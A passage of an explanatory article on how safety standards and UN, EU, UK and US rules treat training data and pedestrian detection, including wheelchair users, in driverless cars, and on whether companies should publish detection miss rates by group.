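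Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds to grasp a complicated scene. A car at 40 km/h covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, so assistance suits a car that has stopped at confusing road works much better than one approaching a person who may step out. In the Austin school-bus violation of January 2026, the car had stopped and sent an appropriate query, but the assistant answered it incorrectly. Companies have not published how often assistants make such errors.

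### What four standards ask of training data

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm from systems that work as designed but have an inadequate design, such as a detector with no broken parts that misses children. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them, then try to reduce both known and unknown hazards. When Koopman's team noticed that a detector had trouble with yellow clothing, an unknown hazard became a known one, which engineers could reduce with new recordings.

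ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related component. Developers write requirements for the data, design and collect the dataset, check it against the requirements, check that the requirements suit the intended use, and then maintain the dataset.

UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The developer has to argue that the training data cover the operating domain and account for gaps. The standard lists topics for developers to consider but sets no pass mark for the finished vehicle.

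The University of York's AMLAS guidance (2021) gives practical criteria for good data. Data should be relevant to the operating domain, complete enough to cover its conditions, accurately labelled, and balanced across the features that matter. The guidance also calls for separate verification data that the people training the model do not see.

None of the four is law by itself, though a regulator or a customer can require a company to follow one. They let the developer decide which groups, conditions and combinations to list, so a dataset can pass every check and still contain a misleading correlation, such as one between wearing a dark coat and crossing the road.

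### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. The rules have two versions because two treaties govern vehicle standards. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into national law. The United States, Canada and China voted for the template, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News).

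Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to the law blog Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules will require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run an audited safety management system. Authorities will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A wheelchair user crossing at dusk is surely foreseeable, so an auditor could ask how well the car detects one. But the main provisions the blog lists include no minimum for any group in the training data. According to the session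 reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

A UN proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* warned that approval authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop machine learning. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system that covers the whole life of the data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan raised the difficulty of finding the root cause of accidents involving end-to-end systems, and the United Kingdom suggested considering rules for what a car should do when expected remote support does not arrive. These are proposals for later amendments. A guidance document on the current rules could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*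 (2026).

The rules also bar systems that rely on real-time learning to modify themselves, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A car therefore cannot unlearn a spurious rule from its training during a drive. The company has to retrain the model and send out an update, which at least lets it test the new version first.

Manufacturers must monitor their cars after deployment and report serious events. The European Commission has used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test warning signs that could support this monitoring. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to other road users separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time left before a collision with an AUC of 0.832. Both measures work only if the car has detected the other road user, so neither can warn about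 a person it missed. Dietterich points out that monitoring can also overlook a near-collision if the pedestrian jumps out of the way, because the car may then record that it kept the required 2 metres from him.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) comes closest to a legal duty to use representative data. Once its obligations apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They will also have to consider the place and setting in which the system will be used, and check the data for gaps and for biases likely to affect people's health and safety.

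But Article 10 does not apply directly to cars. Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the type-approval laws for motor vehicles, from most of the Act's requirements. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Commission could therefore bring Article 10's requirements into vehicle law, but carmakers do not have to meet them until it does.

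The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios. A system that often fails to detect wheelchair users could well pose such a risk, but an authority would need results specifically for wheelchair users to identify the problem.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. Ministers must consult groups that represent road users. Under its 2025 timetable, the government plans to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

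The Act sets no separate minimum level of safety for any group of pedestrians. A fleet could reduce total injuries while injuring more wheelchair users, and arguably still meet the overall aim. The Act's provisions on passenger services mention older and disabled people, but only as passengers. Ministers also have a general duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect people of different ages and races and disabled people. That duty gives them a reason to write fairness between road users into the principles, but does not require them to do so.

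The Act also makes it a crime for companies to give the authorities false safety information or withhold required information. If the authorities asked for miss rates by group, a company could not lawfully hide bad results.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. Because the United States voted for the UN template, it must consider adopting it, but according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country can decline if it explains why in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

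A recall can make a company fix a dangerous behaviour, and NHTSA can check the fix, as it is doing with Waymo's school-bus recall. But neither step requires anyone to examine the training data.

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated systems. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate this reporting for three years, in a reduced form meant to lower the burden on companies. The advocacy group Consumer Reports (2026) wants reports to include the miles driven and any use of remote assistance, because crash counts mean little without a measure of exposure. Counts of collisions with a particular group, such as wheelchair users, also need such a measure.

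### Who should see the data and the results

Some advocates want far more disclosure than any of these laws require. Moura calls for public datasets, a detailed account of how their makers built them, and outside audits that include disabled auditors and have their results published. Consumer Reports argues that without independent review, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. In the group's 2024 survey, 79% of American adults at least somewhat supported a "vision test" for driverless cars.

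The case for keeping the data secret is partly commercial, since a competitor could take just days to copy a collection of rare situations that took years to build. Labelling people by age or disability also costs money.

Privacy is a harder objection to answer. Disabled people already face a good deal of surveillance, and information about a disability can expose them to discrimination if someone identifies them in supposedly anonymous data. Moura therefore wants strict controls on the data and protection for people who choose to share less.

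These objections apply much more strongly to recordings than to results. A table of miss rates by group shows nobody's face and gives competitors little to copy. Testing 20 groups with 300 encounters each would take 6,000 labelled encounters, a small job for a company with a large fleet. The table would also be more useful to a pedestrian than a count of training examples, which does not show whom the detector misses. Investigators trying to explain a failure would still need the training data, but they could examine it in confidence.

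Published results can mislead if the company chooses the test. It could tune its detector to the test images or leave out the hardest conditions. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping the images secret, and could catch more spurious rules by filming in places unlike those the company recorded.
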